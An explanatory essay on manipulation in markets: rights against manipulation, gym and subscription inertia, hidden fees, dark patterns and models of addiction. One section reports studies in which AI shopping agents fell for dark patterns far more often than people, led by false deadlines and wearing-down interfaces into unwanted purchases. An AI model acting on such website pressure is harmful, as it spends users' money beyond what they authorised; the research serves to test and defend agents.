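Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues that it is time to recognise a moral right not to be manipulated, but he is cautious about a general legal right, which risks being vague and too broad. He would begin by prohibiting the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time, because he considers some manipulators to be thieves.

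These examples fit the comparison with theft because the customer never really agreed to the charge. But the argument from consent already covers them, so they do not show that we need a new right. The timed advert would be a better test, but the comparison is weaker there because the buyer knew she was spending $300.

Gibert denies that there is a separate right against manipulation. On her view, manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference. Besides the saleswoman, her examples are a lawyer who calls a charismatic expert witness to win over a jury and a basketball player who taunts an opponent into taking bad shots. Each makes someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything wrong.

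Parmer replies that people dispute the ethics of such tactics in law and sport. He argues that even if the tactics are permissible, manipulation may still be wrong by default, with an exception for competitive activities whose conventions allow it. A hostage-taker has no legitimate complaint when the police lock him up, but this does not show that locking people up is generally compatible with their rights.

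Parmer also challenges Gibert's account of one of her own examples. Molly and Sue both want to date Tom, who is short. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that she has no general theory of such rights, and would need one that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them.

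That combination is not as strange as Parmer suggests. A right not to be misled is fairly clear, and it covers the false clock however we define manipulation. Gibert's view is less helpful about the timed advert, which misleads nobody. The buyer might claim a right that the seller not infer her mood from her past orders. But if he holds those records legitimately, it is hard to see why the inference alone would wrong her, and her complaint is about how he used it.

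Parmer's appeal to conventions supports that complaint. Basketball players know that opponents will taunt them, and shoppers know that shops arrange goods to encourage buying, so both can be on guard. A shopper who does not know that a seller is tracking her moods has not joined any practice in which such tracking is a known tactic.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen goes further than Gibert in one respect, arguing that manipulation as such does not even count against an act, because no feature that makes acts wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case of manipulation. If he is right, the fact that a sale was manipulative does not by itself show that it wronged the buyer. But the clock still involves deception, and the timed advert may still be exploitative.

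### Rights over the mind

Some philosophers and lawyers start with rights over the mind rather than with manipulation. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas argues that people have a moral right against interference with their minds, like the right against interference with their bodies. He appeals to cases in which one person seems to wrong another by influencing her mind, and he also argues that if we own ourselves, we own our minds. The argument from self-ownership is well suited to persuading the many defenders of free markets who also start from the claim that people own themselves.

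The right protects people against some actions that change their mental states through processes that don't respond to the relevant reasons. Altering someone's brain without her consent is the clearest violation. Douglas thinks some psychological methods also violate it, including subliminal images and conditioning with loot boxes, which are bundles of randomised prizes in computer games.

The false clock probably does not violate the right, because the buyer's belief responds to reasons and would disappear if she learned the truth. The shop wrongs her by lying, not by interfering with her mind in Douglas's sense. It is also doubtful that the timed advert violates the right, since the seller did not produce the buyer's mood. The cigarette photograph could come closer to a violation than either if a smoker saw it so often that she developed a disgust unrelated to the actual risk. A right over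 the mind therefore cannot replace a right against deception, but it may matter more for products that train habits.

A legal version of the right would have to be narrower. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, describe the proposed right as one against "significant, nonconsensual interference" with the mind, and one of the rationales they examine rests on an analogy with the body. The word "significant" probably excludes the influence behind most single purchases. Advertisers affect people's moods all day, much as strangers on crowded trains press against each other without violating anyone's right to bodily integrity.

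Bublitz and Merkel have proposed a right to mental self-determination. The name suggests a broader right to control what shapes one's own mind, but nobody controls most of what influences them, so such a right would also need a limit. Freedom of thought already has legal protection, notably in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets states restrict the expression of beliefs but not thought itself. A protection without exceptions would be unworkable if it covered every advert that caught someone at a weak moment, so it is better suited to coercion and indoctrination than to a $300 sale.

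### Vagueness, ordinary life and free speech

Opponents of a right against manipulation say that it would be too vague to guide anyone. The disagreement among accounts of manipulation supports this objection, but people can often follow a standard without agreeing on a definition. Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. Similarly, a seller could ask himself whether a tactic would still work if he told the customer what he was doing.

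The clock would not work if people were told that it restarts at zero. The timed advert would lose much of its appeal if it began "We are showing you this tonight because you seem to be feeling low". By contrast, a smoker can know that the photograph is there to frighten her and still find it frightening, because the danger is real. The saleswoman's tactic falls in between, since a customer who learned why she had shown him the suits first might bargain harder or might not mind.

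The question has limits. Some weaknesses persist after disclosure, so a gambler may keep playing a machine whose methods he understands. A disclosure may also put people off because it is embarrassing rather than because the influence was unfair. But the question would help an honest seller recognise the clearest cases of unfair influence.

A second worry is that the right would condemn much of ordinary life. Buss argues that courtship often involves manipulation, and may even require it. People also flatter nervous guests and hide their irritation to keep a dinner pleasant. One response is that manipulation is only presumptively wrong, and context can remove the presumption, as when a film plays on the audience's emotions. Two people flirting usually know that each is trying to make a good impression. The response is less convincing when one person conceals a fact that the other would care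 about, such as a marriage. Courtship therefore does not show that manipulation is harmless, because its conventions distinguish charm from deceit.

Advertising needs a similar distinction, but with more caution about who draws it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire accuses Akerlof and Shiller of contempt for the choices of people poorer than themselves. She objects that they infer manipulation from choices they consider irrational. A right against manipulation would invite the same error if anyone could invoke it whenever a purchase looked foolish. To avoid this, a buyer should have to identify what the seller did, such as displaying a false deadline, rather than show only that she bought something an economist would not have bought.

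A right against manipulation conflicts with free speech mainly when it is a legal right. A law against manipulation in general would let courts punish a speaker for the way true words affected an audience. Charities, preachers and political campaigners all appeal to emotion, and a government could use such a law against its critics. The law might also cover the cigarette photograph. A narrow ban on false countdown clocks creates little of this risk, because it targets a false statement made to get money. A moral right need not create the risk, since no court has to enforce it.

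### Wrongs to individuals and power over populations

The discussion so far has focused on what a seller does to one buyer. According to a structural criticism of automated influence (the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them accordingly), this focus misses the main problem. Any one targeted message is unlikely to change what a particular person does, and the stakes for her are usually low. But small effects add up across a population, and they give whoever controls the system a power that nobody granted them.

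Suppose an advert timed to people's moods reaches 10 million people and raises each person's chance of buying a $300 machine by one percentage point. It produces 100,000 extra sales worth $30 million. Most recipients are unaffected, and few of the extra buyers could prove that they wouldn't have bought the machine otherwise. The same technique could shift a close election or drive a rival shop out of business, even if no voter or shopper lost much.

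The structural criticism implies that people have to decide together how much power to allow companies. A person can waive her own right against a seller, but she has no individual right to a particular distribution of power, and her clicking "I agree" cannot make a company's power legitimate for everyone else. Giving that power to governments instead might make matters worse, since they already have so much power over their citizens.

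Some who take this view also argue that a seller wrongs each person less when his attempt is unlikely to succeed, because such an attempt shows less disrespect than one that is sure to work. That is doubtful when the seller relies on reaching many people. A fraudster who sends 10 million emails expects nearly all of them to fail, but the pensioner who loses her savings has as strong a complaint as if he had come to her door. The low odds per message may explain why the unaffected majority have little to complain about, but they do not reduce what the seller owes to the people he harms. The concern about power therefore adds to the individual complaint, and it still applies where every individual sale respects the buyer's rights.

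### Which sales violate a moral right

The false clock plausibly violates a moral right. The shop deceives customers to get their money, which wrongs them even if they lose nothing. If a customer buys because of the false deadline, her consent is also defective. Hidden charges and enrolment without real agreement violate the customer's property right more directly, because she never agreed to the payment.

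Reasonable people can disagree about the timed advert. When the sale is for $300, the better view is that the seller harms and exploits the buyer, but that taking her money does not violate her rights unless she has a separate right not to be manipulated. The case for that right is strongest when the seller knows about her condition, times the advert because of it and hides this from her. If he uses the same method to get her life savings, her consent is too weak to permit him to take the money, so she has a complaint even without a separate right against manipulation.

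A shopkeeper who sells the same machine at midnight without knowing that his customer is feeling low may leave her just as badly off, but he does not violate her rights. A shop also does not violate a customer's rights when its display leads him to pay a little more for a sweater he has examined. The cigarette photograph causes distress, but it violates no right if it is accurate, and the smoker may be better off for having seen it.

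## How contracts and interfaces exploit predictable errors

Sellers profit from four common errors. People overestimate how much they will use something, forget to cancel it, overlook a fee that appears late, and give in when refusing is tiring or confusing. Economists and lawyers have measured how each error affects what people buy. Higher sales alone do not prove harm, because a seller can also sell more by helping people find what they want. Researchers therefore also need to check, in each study, whether the buyers ended up worse off.

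### Paying for visits that never happen

A gym profits from overconfidence when a new member chooses a flat fee because she expects to go twice a week. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs from 1997 onwards. Two of the clubs charged $70 to $85 a month for unlimited visits, on a contract that renewed until the member cancelled. They also sold ten-visit passes for $100, which were cheaper for anyone who went fewer than seven times a month.

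The main comparison covers 866 monthly members who paid the full fee without a large employer subsidy. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75 a month and went 4.4 times a month, which works out at $17.27 a visit rather than the $10 they would have paid with a pass. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less with passes. Members who joined in the first six months of the study spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

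On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of her contract, at a cost of $187, although a short letter was enough to cancel. A member who knows she is lazy might overpay on purpose, because a flat fee makes each extra visit free and may get her to the gym more often, but this does not explain the delay in canceling after she stopped going. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that someone who understood her own tendency to procrastinate would have delayed for about two weeks at most, while someone who always expected to cancel soon could easily have delayed for two months.

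They also asked 48 people in a Californian shopping centre how often they would go to their gym in the next month. The average forecast was 9.5 visits, while members in the main study went 4.2 times a month on average. The survey was small and covered different people from the main study, but a customer who expected to go nine or ten times would be right to choose the flat fee.

The $614 measures harm accurately only if members would have gone just as often with passes. It overstates the harm if the flat fee got them to exercise more and they were glad it did. If some visits were worth less than $10 to them, it understates the harm, because with passes they could have skipped those visits and kept the money.

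Better information did not correct the error. One health insurer showed its members two options side by side, 20 per cent off the flat-rate contracts or entry at $6 a visit. The 1,566 who took the monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit. Experience did little to help monthly members either. Those who paid the full fee and stayed on paid $22.56 a visit in the second half of the year, more than in the first half.

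Members on annual contracts did better. They were slightly keener from the start, but their contracts also ended after a year unless they signed up again, and many who rarely went let them lapse. Those who stayed for a second year went six times a month and paid $11.32 a visit.

### Subscriptions that renew unnoticed

When a contract renews automatically, the seller gains every month that a customer pays for something she no longer wants. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, measured this by looking at what happens when a payment card expires or goes missing. The subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the service, so doing nothing cancels the subscription instead of renewing it.

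Researchers followed 635,021 subscriptions to ten large American services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security, between 2018 and 2021. A service lost about 2 per cent of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8 per cent a month in the two months around the replacement of a subscriber's payment card. Purchases of groceries and petrol on the new card returned to the old level, so people had not simply moved their spending to another card.

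From this pattern, Einav and colleagues estimate that in any given month, only 18 per cent of subscribers to an average service think about whether to keep it. If everyone did so every month, many would cancel sooner. Inattention therefore raises a service's revenue by 87 per cent on average, and by between 14 and 230 per cent depending on the service. At the service with the largest increase, customers stayed for 14 months on average, whereas attentive customers would have left after four.

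The same data could also be explained by subscribers knowing what they are paying for but finding it a nuisance to cancel. On that assumption, the increase in revenue is 120 per cent. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the stronger force, but they cannot separate the two. Either way, the seller collects money from people who would otherwise have left. But if the nuisance is real, making everyone renew each month would also inconvenience people who are happy with the service.

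About a fifth of accounts that left a service for two months or more came back during the study period, so some people who dropped out had not lost interest. The estimates also assume that the same people would sign up at the same prices whatever the renewal terms. But Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some customers stay away because they expect to forget to cancel.

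Less financially skilled customers seem to lose the most. Einav and colleagues looked separately at the 1.4 per cent of cardholders who had used a card to borrow cash, which is expensive. Inertia inflated revenue from these people much more than from others. The researchers found no meaningful differences by the demographics of the area where people shopped, so this is not clear evidence that poorer customers lose more.

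Disclosure alone is unlikely to help here, because the charge already appears on every card statement. Requiring subscribers to choose every six months whether to continue might help more. In both models, it would remove nearly half of the extra revenue.

### Fees that appear at the checkout

A website that adds a compulsory fee at the last step benefits while customers are still comparing prices, because the prices they see don't include the fee. The ticket resale site StubHub used to include its fee, about 15 per cent of the ticket price, in the prices it first showed customers. For about ten days in August 2015, it ran an experiment on several million visitors, randomly assigning half its American visitors to see prices without the fee until checkout.

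*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) found that showing StubHub's fee late in the purchase made people 14 per cent more likely to buy and raised spending per visitor by about 21 per cent. At least 28 per cent of the extra revenue came from people choosing more expensive seats. Both groups saw the same tickets at the same final prices, so the difference must come from how StubHub presented the fee. StubHub began showing fees late across the whole site on 1 September.

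Visitors who saw the fee late were 45 per cent less likely to complete the purchase at the final step, but so many more reached that step that total sales still rose. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for cheaper seats. Blake and colleagues suggest that by then people did not want to give up a ticket they had chosen or start searching again.

Buyers saw the total before they paid, and they got better seats for the extra money, so the harm is smaller than the increase in spending. Suppose a customer would buy a $100 seat if she saw full prices. With the fee hidden, she picks a better seat listed at $100 and pays $115. If the better seat is worth $8 more to her than the one she would have bought, she loses $7. If it is worth $20 more, she gains $5. We cannot tell from the experiment how many buyers lost and how many gained. But buyers who see the fee from the start have a more accurate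 idea of what each seat will cost, so their choices are better evidence of what they want.

Showing fees late in the purchase raised spending by 22 per cent among visitors with no recorded history on the site, and still raised it by 15 per cent among those who had visited at least ten times. Frequent visitors may differ in other ways, such as income, but a second comparison also suggests that people learned little. After the whole site switched to showing fees late, buyers who had already seen fees shown this way for ten days spent as much as buyers seeing it for the first time.

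Buyers who were shown the fee late were also slightly more likely to return to StubHub than those who saw full prices upfront. They may have been content, or they may have blamed nobody for a total they had accepted. A company that tracks only how many buyers come back would not learn that some had overspent.

### Interfaces that wear people down

A dark pattern is an interface designed to steer users into choices they would not make if they understood them. Examples include the mattress shop's false clock and a cancellation button hidden behind several menus. According to *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection agencies abroad examined websites and apps in 2024 and found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76 per cent of them.

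Some of these designs exploit fatigue and confusion by making an offer quick to accept and slow to refuse. The seller gains from each person who gives up or clicks the wrong thing. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested this on a large sample of American adults in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). Participants took a privacy survey that ended with an offer of identity-theft protection. A control group could accept or decline immediately. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which recommended accepting and put the refusal behind further screens. A third group saw an aggressive version, which added more screens and made people wait before they could refuse.

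The mild version more than doubled the share of people who signed up, and the aggressive version almost quadrupled it. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* explains that participants believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers took no payments and told them so afterwards.

This is stronger evidence of harm than the StubHub result. Showing the fee late led StubHub customers to buy better seats, but here the service was the same for everyone, and most people turned it down when refusing was easy. Because Luguri and Strahilevitz assigned people to the groups at random, the extra sign-ups came from people who would otherwise have declined. The experiment ended at sign-up, so it does not show how many would have noticed the charge and cancelled, though the subscription study suggests that many would have taken months to do so.

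People with less education were more susceptible to the mild dark patterns than people with more. Only the aggressive ones made participants angry, so a company that wants repeat customers has reason to prefer mild dark patterns, which also give customers less warning to be careful.

In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues describe sceptics of regulation who reply that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves. The other studies give this reply limited support. StubHub's regular visitors overspent less than newcomers but still overspent, and the insured gym members chose the more expensive option when shown both prices.

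### AI agents that shop for people

People can now hand their shopping to AI agents, programs that browse websites and place orders for a user. In a test from late 2025, agents were much worse than people at resisting sites that wear users down, even though agents don't get tired or embarrassed.

*DECEPTICON* (2025) gave 200 experienced web users the same tasks and instructions as a set of AI agents, without warning them about dark patterns. The people fell for the dark patterns in 31 per cent of the tasks generated for the test and 33 per cent of the tasks taken from real websites. The agents fell for them in more than 70 per cent of both kinds of task. Larger models and models that reasoned more were more susceptible.

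One possible reason is that an agent treats a website's claims as information about the task. The mattress buyer reasoned correctly from a false deadline, and a model that reasons well from it will also hurry. People often abandon a task when a website becomes frustrating, as *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) points out. This also protects them, but an agent built to finish its task may keep clicking until it reaches the purchase.

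*SusBench* (2025) added nine common types of dark pattern to 55 real websites and found that some agents were more vulnerable than others to particular types. So a user who has seen her agent untick a box for unwanted insurance can't assume that it will also answer a misleading question correctly.

These results come from agents available in 2025, and later agents may do better, especially if developers train them to recognise such designs. But since larger models did worse in *DECEPTICON*, general improvements in ability may not be enough. The tests also measured whether each design worked, not how much money a user would have lost.

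An agent also changes the argument about consent. If it accepts a hidden subscription, its user has not misjudged the subscription, because she never saw it. The seller can point to the authority she gave the agent, but that authority was only to buy what she asked for.

### Whether careless customers pay for careful ones

Defenders of these pricing methods can reply that one customer's mistake lowers another's price. In the hotel example, competition meant that revenue from the hidden charges lowered the room price for every guest. If this happens widely, protecting careless customers would make careful ones pay more. Whether this happens depends on the product and how much competition the seller faces.

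Suppose two people each use a subscription service for ten months. Serving each of them costs the company $150, and an unused account costs it nothing. If both cancel on time, the company breaks even at $15 a month. If one forgets to cancel and pays for another ten months, the company can break even at $10 a month. The careful customer then pays $100 and the forgetful one pays $200, which covers the remaining $50 of the careful customer's costs.

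Without competition, the service can keep charging $15. The careful customer still pays $150, the forgetful one pays $300, and the extra $150 is profit. Forgetful customers therefore subsidize careful ones only to the extent that competition lowers the price. A lower price can also attract people who would have been better off not buying, as the cheap hotel room did.

The gym study shows how such a subsidy can work. The table compares a flat fee of $75 a month with the cost of the same visits at $10 each, using DellaVigna and Malmendier's attendance figures for members who paid the full fee.

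| Member's place in the range of attendance | Visits a month | Cost with passes | Difference with the flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than 90% of members | 0.24 | $2 | pays $73 more |
| Middle | 3.5 | $35 | pays $40 more |
| Higher than 75% of members | 6.5 | $65 | pays $10 more |
| Higher than 90% of members | 9.7 | $97 | pays $22 less |
| Higher than 95% of members | 11.8 | $118 | pays $43 less |

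Frequent visitors save money, but their savings are only a small part of what the others overpay. A rough estimate that fills in the gaps between these figures puts the overpayments at about $37 a month and the savings at $5 to $6, both averaged across all monthly members. The clubs keep the remaining $32 or so.

How much of that $32 is profit depends on the clubs' costs. If the money pays for rent and equipment that the clubs could not otherwise afford, frequent visitors gain more than the table shows. But the gains go to people who exercise a lot, who are not necessarily the most careful customers. Someone who knows she will go only three times a month buys passes, so she gets none of the discount that frequent visitors get from the flat fee.

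Even if all the money a forgetful subscriber loses went to subsidizing other customers, she would still have a complaint. She did not agree to give a stranger $50, and she gets nothing in return. If Einav and colleagues are right about who forgets, the money also tends to go from people who manage their finances badly to people who manage them well.

StubHub's fee works differently because nobody can avoid it. A buyer who expects the fee pays the same 15 per cent as one who doesn't. She also loses time working out the full price of each ticket or taking it to the checkout to see the total. Visitors who saw the fee late were 56 per cent more likely to look at more than one listing.

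## How addictive products harm people who choose to buy them

Smoking leaves a smoker craving more cigarettes, and the seller profits from the craving. This differs from a gym membership that a customer forgets to cancel, because her past visits don't make her crave more. In economists' three main models of addiction, the customer is carrying out a sensible plan, giving too little weight to her own future, or reacting to a cue that overrides her judgement. The models lead to different conclusions about whether the product harms her and whether a tax would help.

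### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treat past use as a stock that builds up with use and wears off without it. In its simplest form, the stock follows the equation

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + c(t)

where S(t) is the stock in period t, c(t) is the amount used in that period, and d is the share of the stock that wears off each period. Suppose someone smokes ten packs a month and a fifth of the stock wears off each month. Her stock rises from 0 to 10, then 18, then 24.4, and eventually levels off at 50, where ten new packs just replace what wears off. If she then quits, it falls to 40, 32 and 25.6, so she needs about three months to lose half of it.

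A larger stock of past smoking makes a smoker feel worse at any given level of smoking, but it also makes the next cigarette more valuable to her. Someone who has never smoked might rate an ordinary day at 10 without cigarettes and 11 with them. A heavy smoker might rate the same day at 5 without cigarettes and 9 with them. She is worse off than the non-smoker either way, but she gains four points from smoking that day, while the non-smoker would gain only one.

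In Becker and Murphy's model, a smoker foresees the consequences of addiction before she starts. She weighs the pleasure of each cigarette against its price and the future damage to her health and earnings, and smokes only if the pleasure is worth both. If a heavy smoker chose her habit this way, she valued the earlier pleasure more than the later discomfort, and the seller did her no harm overall. The same holds if she cares very little about her future, because Becker and Murphy count even a strong preference for the present as rational, provided it is consistent. But they ask whether someone who ignores the future entirely is rational.

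The model accounts for some behaviour that looks irrational. A strongly addictive product can have a threshold in a person's stock of past consumption. People just below the threshold drift towards abstinence, while people just above it build up a heavy habit, so a few months of stress can push someone over it and leave them with a lasting addiction. Strong addictions also tend to end abruptly, because smoking less today sharply reduces the desire to smoke tomorrow.

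Critics of an earlier version of the theory objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because a death, a divorce or some other event has made them unhappy, and that they would be "even more unhappy" if someone stopped them from using the drug.

An addictive product can harm even a perfectly consistent planner if he starts with the wrong information about the risk. The economist Gruber writes that teenagers "appear to massively understate the risk of addiction". A teenager who underestimates how quickly the effects of past use build up can weigh costs and benefits exactly as Becker and Murphy describe and still acquire a habit he would have paid to avoid.

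### A smoker whose plans change

In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Kőszegi (2001) keep the stock of past use in the model but make the smoker present-biased, like the borrowers who planned to repay early and then postponed. Suppose she gives anything later half its real weight (β = 0.5), and a cigarette gives her 6 units of pleasure now and 10 units of harm from ill health later.

- On the day, the cigarette looks worth 6 − (0.5 × 10) = +1, so she smokes it.
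- The day before, the pleasure and the cost both lay in the future, so it looked worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, and she planned not to smoke.
- Counted without bias, it is worth 6 − 10 = −4.

She counts only 5 of the 10 units of later harm from the cigarette. The other 5 are the internality, and a corrective tax charges her for them when she buys. With a tax of 5, she values the cigarette at 6 − 5 − 5 = −4, as she would with neither the bias nor the tax. In general, if the later harm is H, the uncounted harm is (1 − β)H.

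Any tax above 1 would stop her smoking this cigarette. But with a tax of 2, she would still smoke one that gave her pleasure worth 8, even though it did her harm worth 10. With a tax of 5, she refuses that one too and smokes only those that give her pleasure worth more than 10. If one gives her 12, it looks to her to be worth 12 − 5 − 5 = +2, which equals its real worth of 12 − 10 = +2.

Even on a day she wants to smoke, the tax can benefit her by her own biased reckoning. Suppose it applies today and tomorrow, and that without it she would smoke on both days. With the tax, she loses today's cigarette, which she values at +1, but avoids tomorrow's, which she values at −2, so she gains 1. Each further day the tax applies adds another 2. Gruber and Kőszegi prove a more general version, in which a small tax benefits the smoker as judged from every point in her life.

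The best tax also depends on how well a smoker predicts her own self-control. A self-aware smoker expects to have little self-control tomorrow, so she smokes less today to reduce tomorrow's craving. Gruber and Kőszegi find that the best tax for her is therefore somewhat less than (1 − β)H. The best tax is higher for a naive smoker, who undervalues her future and also wrongly believes that she will quit next month.

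### Cravings set off by cues

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose that an addict sometimes lights a cigarette without wanting it even at that moment, unlike a present-biased smoker, who wants it when she lights it. Their less technical account, *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), explains this by how the brain learns. A fast, simple system learns which situations usually lead to a reward and produces an impulse to act when one of them recurs. Slower reasoning can overrule the impulse. With ordinary goods, the strength of the impulse roughly matches how rewarding the experience was. Addictive drugs act on the system directly, so the impulse grows out of proportion to the pleasure and becomes harder to overrule.

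In the model, a person is always in one of two modes. In the "cold" mode she picks what she prefers, which may include the drug, while in the "hot" mode she uses the drug regardless of what she prefers. Past use makes the hot mode more likely, and so do cues such as a bar where she used to smoke. She knows this and can avoid places with cues, which makes life duller, or enter a clinic, which prevents her from using the drug for a time.

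Bernheim and Rangel simulate a product resembling cigarettes and assume that the chance of unwanted use rises to at most 25 per cent a week. Their simulation shows why determination may not be enough. If the chance stayed at 25 per cent, a smoker who never decided to smoke would have only about a 2 per cent chance of going thirteen weeks without a cigarette. In the simulation, avoiding cues halves the weekly risk, which would raise her chance to about 18 per cent.

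In this simulation, most people smoke intentionally for many years because the damage to their health develops slowly. After nearly 20 years of constant use, they begin to alternate between trying to stop and smoking intentionally. So the same smoker may choose well in one decade but be unable to act on her choices in another.

### What smokers' behaviour shows

Smokers do consider the future. Becker and Murphy point out that cigarette consumption per person in the United States fell by 34 per cent in the 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Gruber and Kőszegi used American birth records from 1989 to 1996, which include how much the mother smoked, to study the period after states had passed cigarette tax rises but before the rises took effect. Women smoked less during this period, even though cigarettes were still at the old price.

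A smoker who ignored the future would have waited for the price to go up before cutting down. But a smoker with consistent plans and a present-biased smoker would both cut down early, since a craving built up now is a burden if they expect to smoke less later. Gruber and Kőszegi could not tell these two apart with their data, and they say they have not proved present bias. Bernheim and Rangel's addicts also look ahead when they are in the cold mode. The birth records are therefore evidence against the view that smokers ignore the future, but they don't show that smokers follow consistent plans. They also cover only women who had just had a baby, who may have had unusual reasons for smoking less.

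Failed attempts to quit are harder to reconcile with a consistent plan. Bernheim and Rangel report that 70 per cent of American smokers in 2000 said they wanted to stop completely, and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, but only 4.7 per cent managed more than three months. A consistent planner might try once to find out how hard quitting is, but this explanation is much less plausible for the average smoker in the early 1990s, who according to Gruber and Kőszegi tried about once every eight and a half months.

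Young smokers also predict their own behaviour badly. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said that they would not be smoking in five years' time, but only 31 per cent of those had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, expectations did not predict quitting. Five years later, 74 per cent of the ones who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of the ones who had expected to carry on. Naive present bias would explain these mistaken predictions, but so would teenagers simply not knowing how addictive cigarettes are.

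Present bias explains well why people put off quitting, since withdrawal hurts now and better health comes later, but it doesn't explain as well why they relapse after months without a cigarette, when the worst of the withdrawal is over. Someone who found each day's cigarette slightly too tempting would be unlikely to last that long. Cues that remind people of the drug explain the timing better. Soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed less than other young male addicts, and Bernheim and Rangel suggest that this was because they met fewer reminders of the drug at home. But Becker and Murphy use the same veterans to support their own model, in which the stress of war raised demand for the drugs and peace lowered it.

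Regret can also help distinguish the models. A consistent planner regrets her habit only if she was unlucky or misinformed, while a present-biased smoker regrets yesterday's cigarette and still wants today's. Some addicts say they knew they were making a mistake while they were making it, which fits only the cue model. They have a motive to say this, though, because it reduces their share of the blame. Bernheim and Rangel accept that nobody can work out from purchases alone how often such mistakes happen, and suggest checking how soon people relapse after they decide to quit for good.

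### A contract to stop smoking

A smoker who doubts her own resolve might want a penalty for failing to quit, just as some people choose to lock away their savings. Someone who always stuck to her plans would have no use for one. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested whether smokers wanted such a penalty by working with a bank in the Philippines, which offered a savings account to randomly chosen smokers. Those who accepted deposited as much as they liked over six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

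Eleven per cent of the smokers offered the account opened one. By the end they had deposited an average of 550 pesos, about $11 or a fifth of a month's income. In a surprise test after twelve months, when no savings were at stake any more, smokers offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the control group had quit, depending on how people who refused the test or could not be found are counted, so the offer raised quitting by roughly a third.

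The upper estimate is hard to believe if the account helped only the people who opened one. A gain of 5.7 percentage points across everyone offered an account would mean that it made about half of those who opened one quit, yet only about a third of them passed the test at six months. The lower estimate is just possible, since it would require the account to have made about 31 per cent of them quit. The paper discloses that Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts online and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

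One smoker in nine signed up for the account, which is evidence against Becker and Murphy's model, at least for those smokers. Both present bias and the cue model could explain why they signed. A present-biased smoker would sign to give her later self a reason not to smoke, but the penalty has to be fairly large to work because she discounts money she will lose in six months just as she discounts her health. In the earlier example, the forfeit would have to exceed 2 to stop a cigarette that a tax of just over 1 would stop. In the cue model, the penalty has no effect during a craving, but it gives smokers a reason to avoid cues beforehand. Someone from the bank also visited each week to collect deposits, which may have helped by adding social pressure.

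Two thirds of those who signed up failed the test and lost their savings. Some had probably overestimated their self-control, in which case a product meant to help them cost them money. Giné and colleagues note that those who failed had made fewer and smaller deposits, which limited their losses, and that some said they had at least smoked less.

### Who gains from a cigarette tax

Gruber and Kőszegi estimate the harm that smokers fail to count when they buy cigarettes. Smokers die 6.1 years earlier than non-smokers on average, and valuing a year at the end of life at $99,110 makes the harm to the smoker about $30 a pack, some 100 times the estimated cost to other people. Gruber and Kőszegi then assume a mild present bias, in which smokers give harm beyond the current month 10% less weight than they otherwise would (β = 0.9), so about $3 a pack goes uncounted. After allowing for smokers'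 awareness of their own bias, most of the estimates of the best tax fall between $1 and $2.90 a pack. They settle on at least $1, at a time when the average American tax was 65 cents. In a later article, Gruber put the figure at $5 to $10.

These calculations depend on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. The 6.1 years is the whole gap between typical smokers and non-smokers, and some of that gap may come from other differences in how they live. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out coughing, illness and every harm except early death.

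Many people also enjoy addictive products without regret. According to Bernheim and Rangel, only 15 to 16 per cent of people who try cocaine become addicted within ten years. Suppose half of smokers are present-biased, with β = 0.5, and the other half have no bias. Each cigarette still does 10 units of harm to the smoker's later health, and the pleasure from cigarettes is spread evenly between 0 and 20, with one cigarette for each unit. The table shows how much each smoker loses by smoking cigarettes that are not worth the harm or giving up cigarettes that are. It leaves out tax payments, which the government can return.

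| Tax per cigarette | Loss to the biased smoker | Loss to the unbiased smoker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 2.5 | 3.125 | 3.125 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

A tax of 5 per cigarette fully corrects the biased smoker's choices but does no good overall, because the unbiased smoker gives up so many cigarettes that were worth smoking. The best tax is 2.5, the average harm per cigarette that the two smokers fail to count. A small tax is fairly safe because, at a tax of 1 for example, the unbiased smoker gives up only cigarettes that were barely worth smoking, while the biased smoker gives up the ones that were worst for her.

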